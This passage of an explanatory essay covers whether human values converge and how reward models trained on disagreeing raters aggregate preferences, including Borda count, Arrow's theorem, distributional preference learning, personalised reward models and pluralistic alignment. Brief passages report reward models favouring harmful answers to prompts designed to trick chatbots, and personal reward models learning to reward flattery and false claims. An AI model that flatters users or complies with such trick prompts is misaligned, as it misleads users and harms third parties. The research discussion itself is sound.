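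*I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a comment in the LessWrong discussion, rejects the argument's assumption that each person has one true set of values against which a wrong set can be compared. People say different things at different times, and anyone who infers their values has to decide how to treat the inconsistencies. If several sets of inferred values are equally faithful to Maria, she can't lose everything whenever a system picks one over another, unless she is already at odds with herself.

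### Are other people paperclippers too?

If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, that fragility seems to apply to humans as well as to machines. Carlsmith has friends who would accept life in an experience machine, or an endless repetition of the best possible moment. If they still held these views after reflection, a future that one of them optimised would be nearly worthless to Yudkowsky, and they would be "paperclippers" relative to him.

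People who agree about ordinary choices can disagree sharply about extreme ones. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would cure a toothache, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, and the negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to train lines that share a track through San Francisco, where it doesn't matter which train a passenger takes, and then run to opposite ends of the map.

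Carlsmith agrees that humans, with their similar bodies, brains and upbringings, are more like each other than like AI systems, but says nobody has shown that they are alike enough for reflection to bring their values together. Yudkowsky argues that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to wrong predictions, but that goals don't get corrected in the same way. An AI system that resolves its inconsistencies could therefore end up with any of a huge number of coherent goals. Humans also have many inconsistent motives, so the same reasoning suggests that two people could reflect carefully and end up with very different values.

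Ordinary selfishness adds to the problem. If Bob wants pleasure and status for himself, and Sally wants them for herself, they have the same kind of values but conflicting aims, like the two mothers competing for one school place.

Taken far enough, the argument implies that you should trust nobody but yourself, and not even yourself next week, since a book or a love affair might change your values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this, and thinks a great many humans would create a future far better than paperclips. But he argues that avoiding the conclusion requires weakening the premises or giving evidence that people would converge.

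The surveys provide a little of that evidence. People generally rate Schwartz's values between fairly and very important, so they seem to differ more in how they weight the values than in which ones they have. In the model above, differences in weight cause little loss. But the surveys can't show what people would count as pleasure or benevolence if they could create anything at all. Two people could both give pleasure a weight of 5 but hardly agree on what counts as pleasure when someone tries to produce as much of it as possible.

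Another reply is that people's values refer to one another. Part of what Maria wants is for her son to get what *he* wants, and she may want the same, less strongly, for strangers. If she became all-powerful, optimising her values would mean serving theirs too. One participant in the discussion argued that this link would keep people's values from diverging even under extreme optimisation. This seems the best reason to expect a kind person to make a tolerable dictator. But her concern for others would have to survive both reflection and power, and several participants doubted that anyone should trust themselves with that much power.

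Another reader argued that if other people's different values were a threat, population growth would be bad for each of us because it reduces our share of power. Yet few people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of eight billion, since other people also trade and invent things. The reply was that Carlsmith's argument concerns what someone would do with the whole universe, not how people behave in everyday life. That answer is correct, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on imagining one agent in control of everything.

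Carlsmith takes a similar view. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, rival powers and the need to cooperate stop any one of them from imposing their ideal world on the rest. He suggests that alignment may have less to do with values, and more to do with the balance of power, than it first appears. But he warns that having many competing AI systems would be no better for humans if none of the systems cared about them and humans had nothing to bargain with.

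### Agreeing now and disagreeing later

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether people would converge on a very good future if no disaster prevented them. The essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, an assumption similar to the fragility premise but milder.

People with different moral views already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. According to the essay, this is weak evidence of deeper agreement, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Suppose one person thinks a good life consists of pleasure and another thinks it consists of getting what you want. Both will vote for a new hospital. But if technology later lets them redesign lives completely, the first may aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, which the second would regard as a disaster.

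Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against new plural marriages. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If people hold a view partly because they would suffer for dissenting, they may not keep it once they no longer depend on their neighbours.

Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres in any direction are still close, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. If each walked in a straight line in a random direction, the average distance between them would be 4/π, or about 1.27, times the distance each had walked. The comparison assumes that nothing steers them towards the same place. Two people walking downhill into the same valley would get closer, so whether reflection separates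 people depends on whether something in moral thinking leads them towards the same conclusions.

Forethought thinks reflection probably wouldn't bring people's values together if there are no moral facts independent of what people prefer. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which possible experiences contain the most of it, and which physical structures produce it most efficiently. Removing factual mistakes and contradictions wouldn't settle all of these questions, and people could also disagree about how to reflect.

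Agreement is more likely if moral realism is true, meaning that there are objective moral facts. But most people might find those facts alien, and might prefer not to learn them or not to act on them. Superintelligent advisers wouldn't necessarily help, because people could ask them only for better ways to advance the views they already hold, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

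The essay also considers the hope that moral progress will continue. It accepts that views on slavery, democracy and the status of women have improved, and that values have broadly become more liberal. But people who hold modern values will naturally see the changes that led to them as improvements. The divergence between countries since 1981 further weakens the case for convergence, at least on questions of personal freedom.

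These arguments show that we shouldn't count on convergence. They are weaker reasons to expect extreme divergence, because they assume that people will want to follow their theories to extreme conclusions. One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that people mostly use moral theories to justify intuitions they already have. A utilitarian who saw that her theory recommended filling the galaxy with identical blissful brains might revise the theory instead of acting on it.

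### Sharing instead of agreeing

People whose values never converge might still compromise, just as people who don't care about one another's dinners can accept a rule that feeds everyone. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay concluded that it is sometimes enough for the target to include a person's values without being controlled by them.

Just as a target can give each person the lunch they prefer, it could give each group the future its moral view favors. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia, and a small minority want to create as much happiness as the universe can hold. Forethought suggests that the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all other reachable galaxies. Each group would regard the result as nearly ideal, whereas a contest for control could leave either with nothing. Groups could also create things that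 both value. If one cares about bliss and another about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

Such bargains work best when one side wants a limited amount or when the same resources can serve both sides, and less well when both sides want as much as possible of incompatible things. A group that regards another's utopia as an atrocity will still object if it's in a different galaxy. Anna would object to pig farms in Tom's galaxy for the same reason that she objects to his sandwich. Forethought also considers threats, in which a group demands concessions in return for not creating something that another group abhors.

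The possibility of trade is one reason Forethought is not more pessimistic. One of the essay's authors used to think that, if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. After considering these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. This is a judgment, not a calculation, but it shows how someone can doubt that people will agree and still expect them to create a much better future than one filled with paperclips.

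### A common core of morality

C. S. Lewis thought people already agree on the essentials. In *The Abolition of Man*, he argued that cultures and religions throughout the world have recognised the same objective moral law, which he called the Tao. He added an appendix of quotations from many traditions to show how similar their teachings are. In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith says these illustrate the point but don't establish it. Because Lewis chose the quotations for their similarity, they can't show how much the traditions disagree.

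Schwartz and Bardi's data are better evidence for a common core, since they asked thousands of people to rate the same values. Benevolence ranked high, roughly as Lewis would have predicted. But they attribute this agreement to societies' need for cooperation to survive, which would produce it whether or not there is an objective moral law. If the core exists because it helps people live together in groups, it may provide no guidance on questions that no group has faced, such as which new kinds of mind to create.

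Lewis would have objected to settling those questions by preference. He imagined a generation with enough scientific power to decide what all later generations would value. If its members believed in the Tao, they would pass on values that bound them too, as old birds teach young ones to fly. Otherwise they would be more like poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Carlsmith notes that extrapolated volition is open to the same objection, because it only spreads the power among the people alive at the time.

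A moral realist can answer Forethought's picture of diverging walkers by saying that careful reflection leads people to converge on what Lewis called the Tao. But a common core of values doesn't prove realism, and even if realism is true, the core may leave out part of the moral truth. Many societies, for example, accepted slavery for thousands of years. Lewis allowed for reform, but only by people who understood the spirit of the tradition, and Anna and Tom could each claim to understand it. Anna would say that she is extending mercy to pigs, and Tom that mercy has always been compatible with eating them.

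## What does a single reward model learn from people who disagree?

Developers train chatbots without waiting for Anna and Tom to finish reflecting. They show someone two replies to the same request, ask which is better, and repeat this with many people and many requests. They then fit a reward model to these judgments and train the chatbot to give replies that the model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model gives each reply a single score even when people disagree, so fitting it settles the disagreement by some rule, whether or not anyone chose that rule.

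### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) is the score of reply *x*, the chance that a person chooses *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(r(y) − r(x))).

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With only two options, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the logarithm of the odds, so if *x* wins 73 comparisons out of 100, its lead is ln(73/27), or about 1.

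The formula uses the same *r* for everyone, so it treats people who choose the less popular reply as sharing everyone else's preferences and making a random mistake. That may be roughly true when people judge which of two translations is more accurate, but it is false of Maria, who orders vanilla every time because she likes it.

### Forty people with an allergy

Suppose an assistant orders ice cream for 100 people. Sixty of them mildly prefer pistachio to vanilla, and the other 40 are allergic to pistachio. Let vanilla be worth 0 to everyone, and pistachio +1 to each of the 60 and −10 to each of the 40. Each person compares the two flavours once and picks the one that is better for them. Pistachio wins 60 of the 100 comparisons, so the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in its favour. But the average value of serving pistachio to everyone is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) =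 −3.4.

Training the chatbot can then turn a narrow majority into a near-certainty. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies the chatbot's original odds of choosing one option over another by exp(*k* × gap), where *k* is how hard the developers push for high scores. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to order either flavour, it will order pistachio 60% of the time when *k* is 1 and 98% when *k* is 10.

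More comparisons wouldn't help, because they show how many people prefer each flavour but not how strongly. If the 40 people merely disliked pistachio, at −1 each, they would make the same choices, but the average would be +0.2 and pistachio would be the right order.

This calculation assumes that people always pick what is better for them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead gives each person their own Bradley–Terry formula, so that people with weak preferences choose less consistently. The 60 would then pick pistachio only 73% of the time, and it would win about 44% of all comparisons. The gap would be about −0.25, in vanilla's favour. Inconsistent choices therefore carry some information about how much people care, but not enough to rely on. If the 60 preferred pistachio by 3 instead of 1, it would win 57% of comparisons even though its average value would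 still be 2.2 below vanilla's.

The problem disappears if the assistant knows who is asking. It can then learn a separate gap for people with the allergy, order pistachio for the 60 and vanilla for the 40, and achieve an average of 0.6. If it doesn't know, it can ask. Suppose the question annoys everyone slightly, at a cost of 0.1. Asking is still the best policy, but a reward model trained on people's choices won't rank it first:

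| Policy | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order pistachio | 1 | −10 | −3.4 | 60% |
| Ask first | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Order vanilla | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |

The 60 people who want pistachio would rather get it without answering a question, and they outvote the people who need the assistant to ask. Raters who thought about other customers might choose differently, so it matters whether developers ask raters what they want for themselves or what the assistant should do for everyone.

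### Borda's rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general result about what a reward model learns from people who disagree. The paper uses *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as an allergy. In its example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give such information low scores, although it matters a great deal to the students who need it.

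Their theorem is that, with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks options by *Borda count*. This is a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning against another option picked at random. For *n* options,

B(a) = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ P(a over b),

where the sum covers every other option *b*. The last column of the table gives the Borda counts of the three policies.

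The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward model that can give each option any score. The theorem holds because, at the best fit, the predicted share of comparisons each option wins must equal the actual share. Otherwise, a small change to the option's score would improve the fit. Raising an option's score raises its predicted share, so the options with higher scores must be those that win more often.

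Borda count doesn't always favour the majority's first choice. Suppose the menu has five flavours, the 60 put pistachio first, and the 40 put it last. Pistachio's count is 60%. If everyone puts strawberry second, it beats three of its four rivals on every list, so its count is 75% and it wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. Critics complain that the rule rewards bland options.

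Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the scores rank options by average utility: people's departures from the average must be independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and that distribution can't be too unusual. Ordinary noise may meet this condition, but an allergy doesn't, because it affects one flavour far more than the others. They prove that no method can always recover this ranking from this kind of comparison, however many comparisons it gets.

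### How other options change the result

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Counting each person's choice in every pair gives red 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model would favour red, although three of the five put blue first. If green weren't an option, blue would beat red by three to two.

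Everyone in this example ranks green directly below red, so adding green is like adding a slightly worse copy of red. Language models produce many such copies because they can phrase the same answer in dozens of ways. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reply's score may therefore depend on how many near-duplicates are in the sample. They describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with close neighbours, but someone still has to decide what counts as close.

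Borda count also gives people a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three people who like blue best pretended to like red least, the totals would be blue 6, green 5 and red 4, and blue would win.

Real reward models can't give every reply an independent score, because they have to judge replies that nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model which scores replies by a weighted sum of their features may rank one reply above another that everyone prefers. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, so the best overall fit may misrank a pair on which everyone agrees.

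### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Changing the voting rule won't remove all these oddities. Kenneth Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. It shows that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, so does the group;
- the group's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how people rank those two;
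- no single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Borda count breaks the second condition, since adding green changed whether red or blue came out ahead. Deciding each pair by majority vote meets all three but may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose Maria ranks vanilla above pistachio above chocolate, Tom ranks pistachio above chocolate above vanilla, and Anna ranks chocolate above vanilla above pistachio. Majorities then prefer vanilla to pistachio, pistachio to chocolate, and chocolate to vanilla, a cycle that no set of scores can represent.

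Arrow's theorem doesn't show that aligning an AI system with many people is impossible. A system that gives each person their own flavour doesn't need a group ranking of flavours, and the theorem doesn't cover rules that use more information than rankings. It also doesn't explain the original pistachio problem. That problem has only two options, so a majority vote meets all of Arrow's conditions and still harms 40 people.

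Another way to deal with circles is to choose at random. A *maximal lottery* assigns each option a probability so that, on average, no other choice beats the lottery in a majority vote. For Maria, Tom and Anna, it gives each flavour a one-third chance. *Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to language models by training a model to produce replies that people would prefer to any rival model's.

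Gölz and colleagues compared this method with RLHF by their *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. They put every utility between 0 and 1 and let β stand for how reliably people choose the option they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

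At β = 5, this limit is about 2.5, so for some populations no method can achieve more than about 40% of what was possible. When β is large, Nash learning comes close to the limit, while RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as high. If developers also require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

These are worst cases, and they don't show how much utility real chatbots lose. A lottery also wouldn't protect the people with the allergy if everyone always chose their own favourite, because pistachio would beat both asking and vanilla by 60 to 40 and the maximal lottery would pick it every time.

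### Adding up how much people care

The economist John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging theorem in 1955. If each person's preferences among gambles and the group's all meet the usual conditions for consistency, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to methods that use only people's rankings, and a weighted sum also uses the strength of their preferences.

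But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so we still need a way to compare Maria's utility with Tom's when they have to share one tub. If we multiplied the utilities of the 60 pistachio lovers by ten, none of them would choose differently, even among gambles. Yet the average utility of pistachio would rise from −3.4 to +2, making pistachio the right order.

A common solution is to score everyone's preferences on the same range, say from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. If pistachio and vanilla are the only options, an allergic reaction then counts for no more than missing a favourite flavour, and pistachio wins again. Adding something much worse to the list, such as a broken leg, would restore most of the difference between the two harms. But it seems odd that the right dessert should depend on whether the list includes an unrelated option.

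Even when utilities share a common scale, there is more than one reasonable way to combine them. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Adding people's utilities ranks the two replies equally, but multiplying them favours the first, which treats people more evenly.

Developers could learn more about strength of preference by asking each person more than one question. Suppose two replies each win half the time, either because nobody cares which they get or because people are split into two equal camps with strong opposing views. One answer per person can't distinguish these cases. But if each person compares the same pair twice, those who don't care will often contradict themselves, and those in the camps rarely will. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person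 are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. The time people take to answer may also help show how strong their preferences are.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a different remedy, *distributional preference learning*, which gives each option a range of possible scores. In one version, each option has an average score μ and a spread σ, and the chance that someone chooses *a* over *b* is

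Φ((μₐ − μ_b)/√(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*. A large spread suggests that something hidden affects how people rate the option.

This method couldn't detect the allergy from comparisons between pistachio and vanilla alone, because many combinations of averages and spreads predict a 60–40 split. It needs comparisons with other flavours too. If pistachio beats the most popular flavours 60% of the time but also loses 40% of the time to flavours that hardly anyone likes, a large spread explains both results better than a middling score does.

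The researchers tested the method on comparisons that Anthropic had collected. Raters had judged half of the pairs by which reply was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, but the reward model's training data didn't show which standard applied to each pair. The replies explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness data, 77% when it learned only from the harmlessness data, and 53% when it learned from both, so the method detected that information was missing from the combined data.

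They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases. The best distributional model did so in 32% of cases using its average scores, but in only 13% using the bottom 1% of each answer's range of scores. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from scoring answers cautiously, and the distribution made it possible to apply that caution to the right answers.

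The same caution would protect people with allergies, because pistachio's lowest scores would be very low. But it also gives anyone with a strong enough objection something like a veto. If fish disgusted a few raters as much as pistachio harms others, a cautious system would stop serving fish to everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

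### How much do real raters disagree?

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* examined how 1,500 people in 75 countries answered an open question about how an AI language model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Friendliness and helpfulness came next at 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22% each.

These figures don't show that half the respondents are indifferent to truth. People wrote about 40 words on average and mentioned whatever came to mind, so they may have left out things they took for granted. Classifying the answers also required judgment, and two researchers who coded the same sample agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All the respondents were English-speaking online workers, and few were from Africa or South America.

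Direct conflicts are better evidence of disagreement because they don't depend on what people forgot to mention. About 15% of respondents commented on whether an AI system should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed views. One respondent wanted to feel as if they were talking to a real person, while others found the idea creepy or worried that it would replace human relationships. Of the 11% of respondents who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% were in favour and 23% were against, often because they considered the restrictions censorship.

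If the people with a clear view on human-likeness voted on two replies that differed only in how human-like they were, the more human-like one would win by 131 to 76. A Bradley–Terry model would learn to score that reply about 0.54 higher, and the 76 people in the minority would get a chatbot with a manner they had asked it not to have. The pistachio example has the same problem, though presumably most of these 76 people have less at stake.

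People who ask for the same thing may also mean different things by it. Among those who wanted truthfulness, some asked for reliable sources or expert consensus, while others asked for all sides of a question or for knowledge even if it is unpopular. Many requests also depended on context, such as the request to avoid abusive language unless the user asks for it. A choice between two replies doesn't record what people meant or how their requests depended on context.

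People may choose replies that don't match what they ask for. Of 50 participant conversations with chatbots that the researchers checked, twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a reward model trained on the choices of people who want the truth could still learn to favour errors.

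### A reward model for each group or person

Developers can reduce the conflict by fitting separate reward models to groups of people who answer alike, but the results depend on how they choose the groups. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, used a language model to write short descriptions of the values that might explain each rater's judgments. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the information in those judgments that helped predict the rater's other answers. Grouping raters by these descriptions predicted their judgments far better than using the same number of demographic groups. This fits the surveys in which most differences in values are between people in the same country.

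A separate model for every person would need more data than most people provide. The usual solution is to learn a few factors from everyone, such as sweetness and nuttiness in ice cream, and then estimate each person's coefficients. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found that a fairly small set of preferences accounts for much of the variation between people. *EpiPersona* (2026) cautions that simplified dimensions may miss some of the diversity. The factors are unlikely to include an allergy that only one person in a thousand has.

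Rare traits also take more data to detect in a particular person. Suppose 40% of customers are allergic to pistachio and never choose it, while the rest choose it over vanilla 73% of the time. If a customer chooses vanilla three times in a row, the probability that she is allergic is 97%. If only 1% of customers had the allergy, the same three choices would put the probability at only 34%, and asking her directly would be quicker than waiting for more choices.

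Tests of personal reward models show modest gains so far. *Personalized RewardBench* tested models on pairs of good answers, only one of which met a particular user's criteria, and the best model scored below 76%. The main scores came from models that had no information about the user, so they mostly reflect how far personal criteria overlap with what people generally want. Adding the user's past questions made the models less accurate, but first turning those questions into a list of explicit criteria brought accuracy back to its earlier level and often above it.

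The benchmark also compared methods designed for personalisation with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, using the same eight-billion-parameter language model. The ordinary model scored between 58% and 61%. Two of the personalised methods reached about 67% on questions about lifestyle and society but did no better than the ordinary model on art and entertainment. Another scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The benchmark has only one question per user, so the personalised methods might do better with a longer history.

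A developer who has learned what Maria likes still has to make the chatbot act on it. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes several options, from training a separate chatbot for each user to having a shared chatbot write several replies and letting Maria's reward model pick the best. Picking a reply takes much less computation than training a chatbot for each user, but it can't help if all the replies are alike. That is a real risk, since Sorensen found that the usual training to follow instructions makes models settle on one answer to questions that have many good ones.

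A personal reward model may also learn to reward flattery. In one of the conversations checked for *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, a user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda. A model trained only on this person's ratings would give higher scores to false answers. Some respondents asked for replies that agreed with their religious views, but 1% explicitly didn't want the system to adapt to them. Rewarding friendliness may also reduce accuracy, as training models to be warmer did in an experiment the paper cites.

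The most serious drawback of personal reward models is the loss of limits that protect other people. In the experiment with Anthropic's data, the reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for the one trained only on harmlessness. Someone who cares only about getting help could end up with a model like the one trained on helpfulness. The people whom its answers might hurt don't rate them, so their interests don't affect the scores.

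Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues have therefore proposed "personalisation within bounds", which lets people adapt a model as they like within rules that a community shares. That would work well for tastes in ice cream or in how formal a chatbot sounds. But people also disagree about where the bounds should be, as their views on safety restrictions show, and giving each person their own reward model can't settle a disagreement about what other people's models may do.

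## What could AI be aligned with if human values are not one thing?

Some researchers think the problem with reward models starts when developers treat people's preferences as values, before anyone combines those preferences. They have proposed several other targets, most of which don't require people to value the same things.

### What alignment papers mean by "values"

Smart and colleagues studied how often alignment researchers use preferences in place of values. They started with four much-cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept 94 in which values were a central concern. Two members of the team read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

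Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined values nor described what the term meant, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. Only 9% based values on principles. Although 90% treated values as measurable, 91% didn't specify whose values.

These figures are rough. Two readers of the same paper agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined values, but after correcting for chance, their agreement was only 0.22 out of 1. The corrected score was higher, at 0.47, for whether a paper relied on preferences or principles. All four starting papers also helped to establish training on human preferences, and papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too, so the review is a better guide to the research behind today's chatbots than to everything people have written about alignment.

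A comment under *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug* gives an example of a preference that depends on a belief. Someone wants to go to a shop only because they think it has the food they want. When they learn that it is closed, they no longer want to go, although they care about the same things as before. A system that had recorded the trip as one of their values would wrongly record a change in those values.

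Smart and colleagues prefer to treat human values as a category whose members vary greatly with culture and circumstances, as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett treats emotions. On that view, a list of values drawn up in one place may be a poor guide to what people value in another.

### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. A good waiter similarly follows the standards of his role. He brings Maria vanilla because she ordered it, but he won't take another customer's wallet to pay for her second scoop, even if that would please her. Everyone with a stake in an AI system's role would negotiate its standards, and different systems would follow different ones.

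Part of the paper's case against preferences is technical. Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour often assume that the chance of a choice *c* is proportional to

exp(β × U(c)),

where U(c) is how much the person values the result and β is how reliably they choose what they value. If we reverse the signs of both β and U, their product stays the same, and so does every prediction. Someone who loves vanilla and usually picks what she loves therefore behaves exactly like someone who hates vanilla and usually picks what she hates. The paper cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations of behaviour doesn't rule out such absurd ones. A role can supply an assumption that the choices don't, for example that a customer who orders vanilla wants vanilla.

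The paper also argues that developers confuse judgments about whether a reply meets a particular standard with judgments about which reply a person prefers all things considered. Separating the two could help the 40 customers with a pistachio allergy, who were outvoted by the 60 who didn't want to answer a question. If developers instead asked those 60 whether a careful waiter should check for allergies, most would probably say yes.

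Role norms deal well with tastes, because a good assistant finds out what each person likes. They can also make some moral conflicts easier to live with. Anna and Tom might agree that an assistant should find Tom a ham recipe without lecturing him, help Anna write a leaflet against pig farming, and not lie to either of them. They could accept this without agreeing about pigs, although Anna would give up more than Tom.

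Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that if the people who negotiate the norms hold harmful values, the procedure may endorse those values. Where bribery is normal, for example, people might expect a good office assistant to arrange bribes. A defender of role norms could answer that the people who lose from bribery are stakeholders too and have to agree. That helps if they can safely refuse, but people with little power often accept bad terms, and animals such as pigs can't negotiate.

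### Asking people how they choose

Klingefjord and colleagues keep values as the target, in Taylor's sense of criteria for choosing, but collect them in a new way, by breaking each value down into the particular things a person pays attention to when choosing. "Honesty" is too vague to count as one value. Someone who cares about honesty may attend to how strong the evidence is, how others could misread their words, or whether what they say feels true to them. A developer can check a chatbot's reply against each of these more easily than against the word "honesty".

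The method, called moral graph elicitation, has five steps:

1. A participant picks one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.
2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews the participant about what the reply should take into account. If the participant offers a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asks about choices they have made themselves or about someone they admire.
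3. The chatbot turns the answers into a "values card", which the participant can edit.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a character moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three and judges whether the character became wiser.
5. If a majority agree that the character did, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation.

The cards and arrows make up the *moral graph*. The researchers find the best values for a situation using PageRank, an algorithm Google's founders developed to rank web pages. It passes support along the arrows. Suppose people judge value B wiser than A and C wiser than B, but nobody has compared A with C. With PageRank's usual settings, A gets about 18% of the total weight, B 34% and C 47%. C benefits from B's advantage over A, which a count of direct votes would ignore.

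The researchers tried the method on 500 Americans representative in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value's final position was fair.

A little evidence, from one value on one question, also suggests that the method identifies expertise without anyone choosing the experts. In 60 of the conversations, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people's judgments were added, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. Participants were as likely to endorse cards written for other questions as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2%). This may mean that values carry over to new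 situations, or only that participants would endorse any card that sounded kind.

Maria's love of vanilla wouldn't get a card, because it isn't something she wants to honour or live up to. Her idea of hospitality might get one, and a system that followed it would try to find out what each guest likes. On abortion, the cards describe how to advise the girl, for example by encouraging her to make her own choice or helping her find people with more life experience. People who disagree about abortion can agree about much of this.

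But they still disagree about whether abortion is wrong. Similarly, Anna wants Tom to stop eating ham, and a wiser conversation about dinner may not get him to stop. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that many conflicts are illusory, because one side is repeating a slogan or has a different situation in mind, and that people can often settle a real conflict by finding a value that balances both concerns. The researchers left the remaining conflicts, about 4%, out of the graph. They expect struggles over power to show up as cycles, like those that majority votes can produce, and they found only one small cycle. However, the arrows connect fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of the 85 values, so many disagreements had no chance to appear.

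The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-4 may have influenced the results. They had prompted it to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have approved the changes partly because the stories were well told. Using real stories from people's conversations would help, as would a trial in countries with very different cultures, which the researchers have not yet run.

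### Three ways to represent disagreement

*Pluralistic alignment* means designing AI systems to reflect the variety of people's values instead of averaging them. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues divided it into three forms, which Kazeev and Phan summarise. The first is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable.

| Form | What the model does | "Which flavour should I get?" | "Is it wrong to eat ham?" |
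|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the range of reasonable answers | Describes several good choices | Explains both Anna's view and Tom's |
| Steerable | Takes on a particular perspective when asked | Chooses as someone who loves nuts would | Answers as a vegetarian or an observant Muslim would |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as some population does | Picks pistachio 60% of the time if 60% of people prefer it | Says yes as often as people in that population do |

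For tastes, the steerable form is the most useful because it can follow one person's preferences. The distributional form serves individuals poorly. If 60% of customers want pistachio and 40% want vanilla, a model that picks at random in those proportions will satisfy 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of them. Always choosing pistachio would satisfy 60%. Matching the distribution makes more sense for predicting survey results.

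The Overton form may help Tom think about moral questions, but it isn't enough for a system that does his shopping, because the system must either buy the ham or not. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable. Kazeev and Phan point out that about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. If a developer's system adopts this view where most people hold it, the developer endorses a practice that the big AI companies publicly reject. Otherwise, the developer overrules the local majority.

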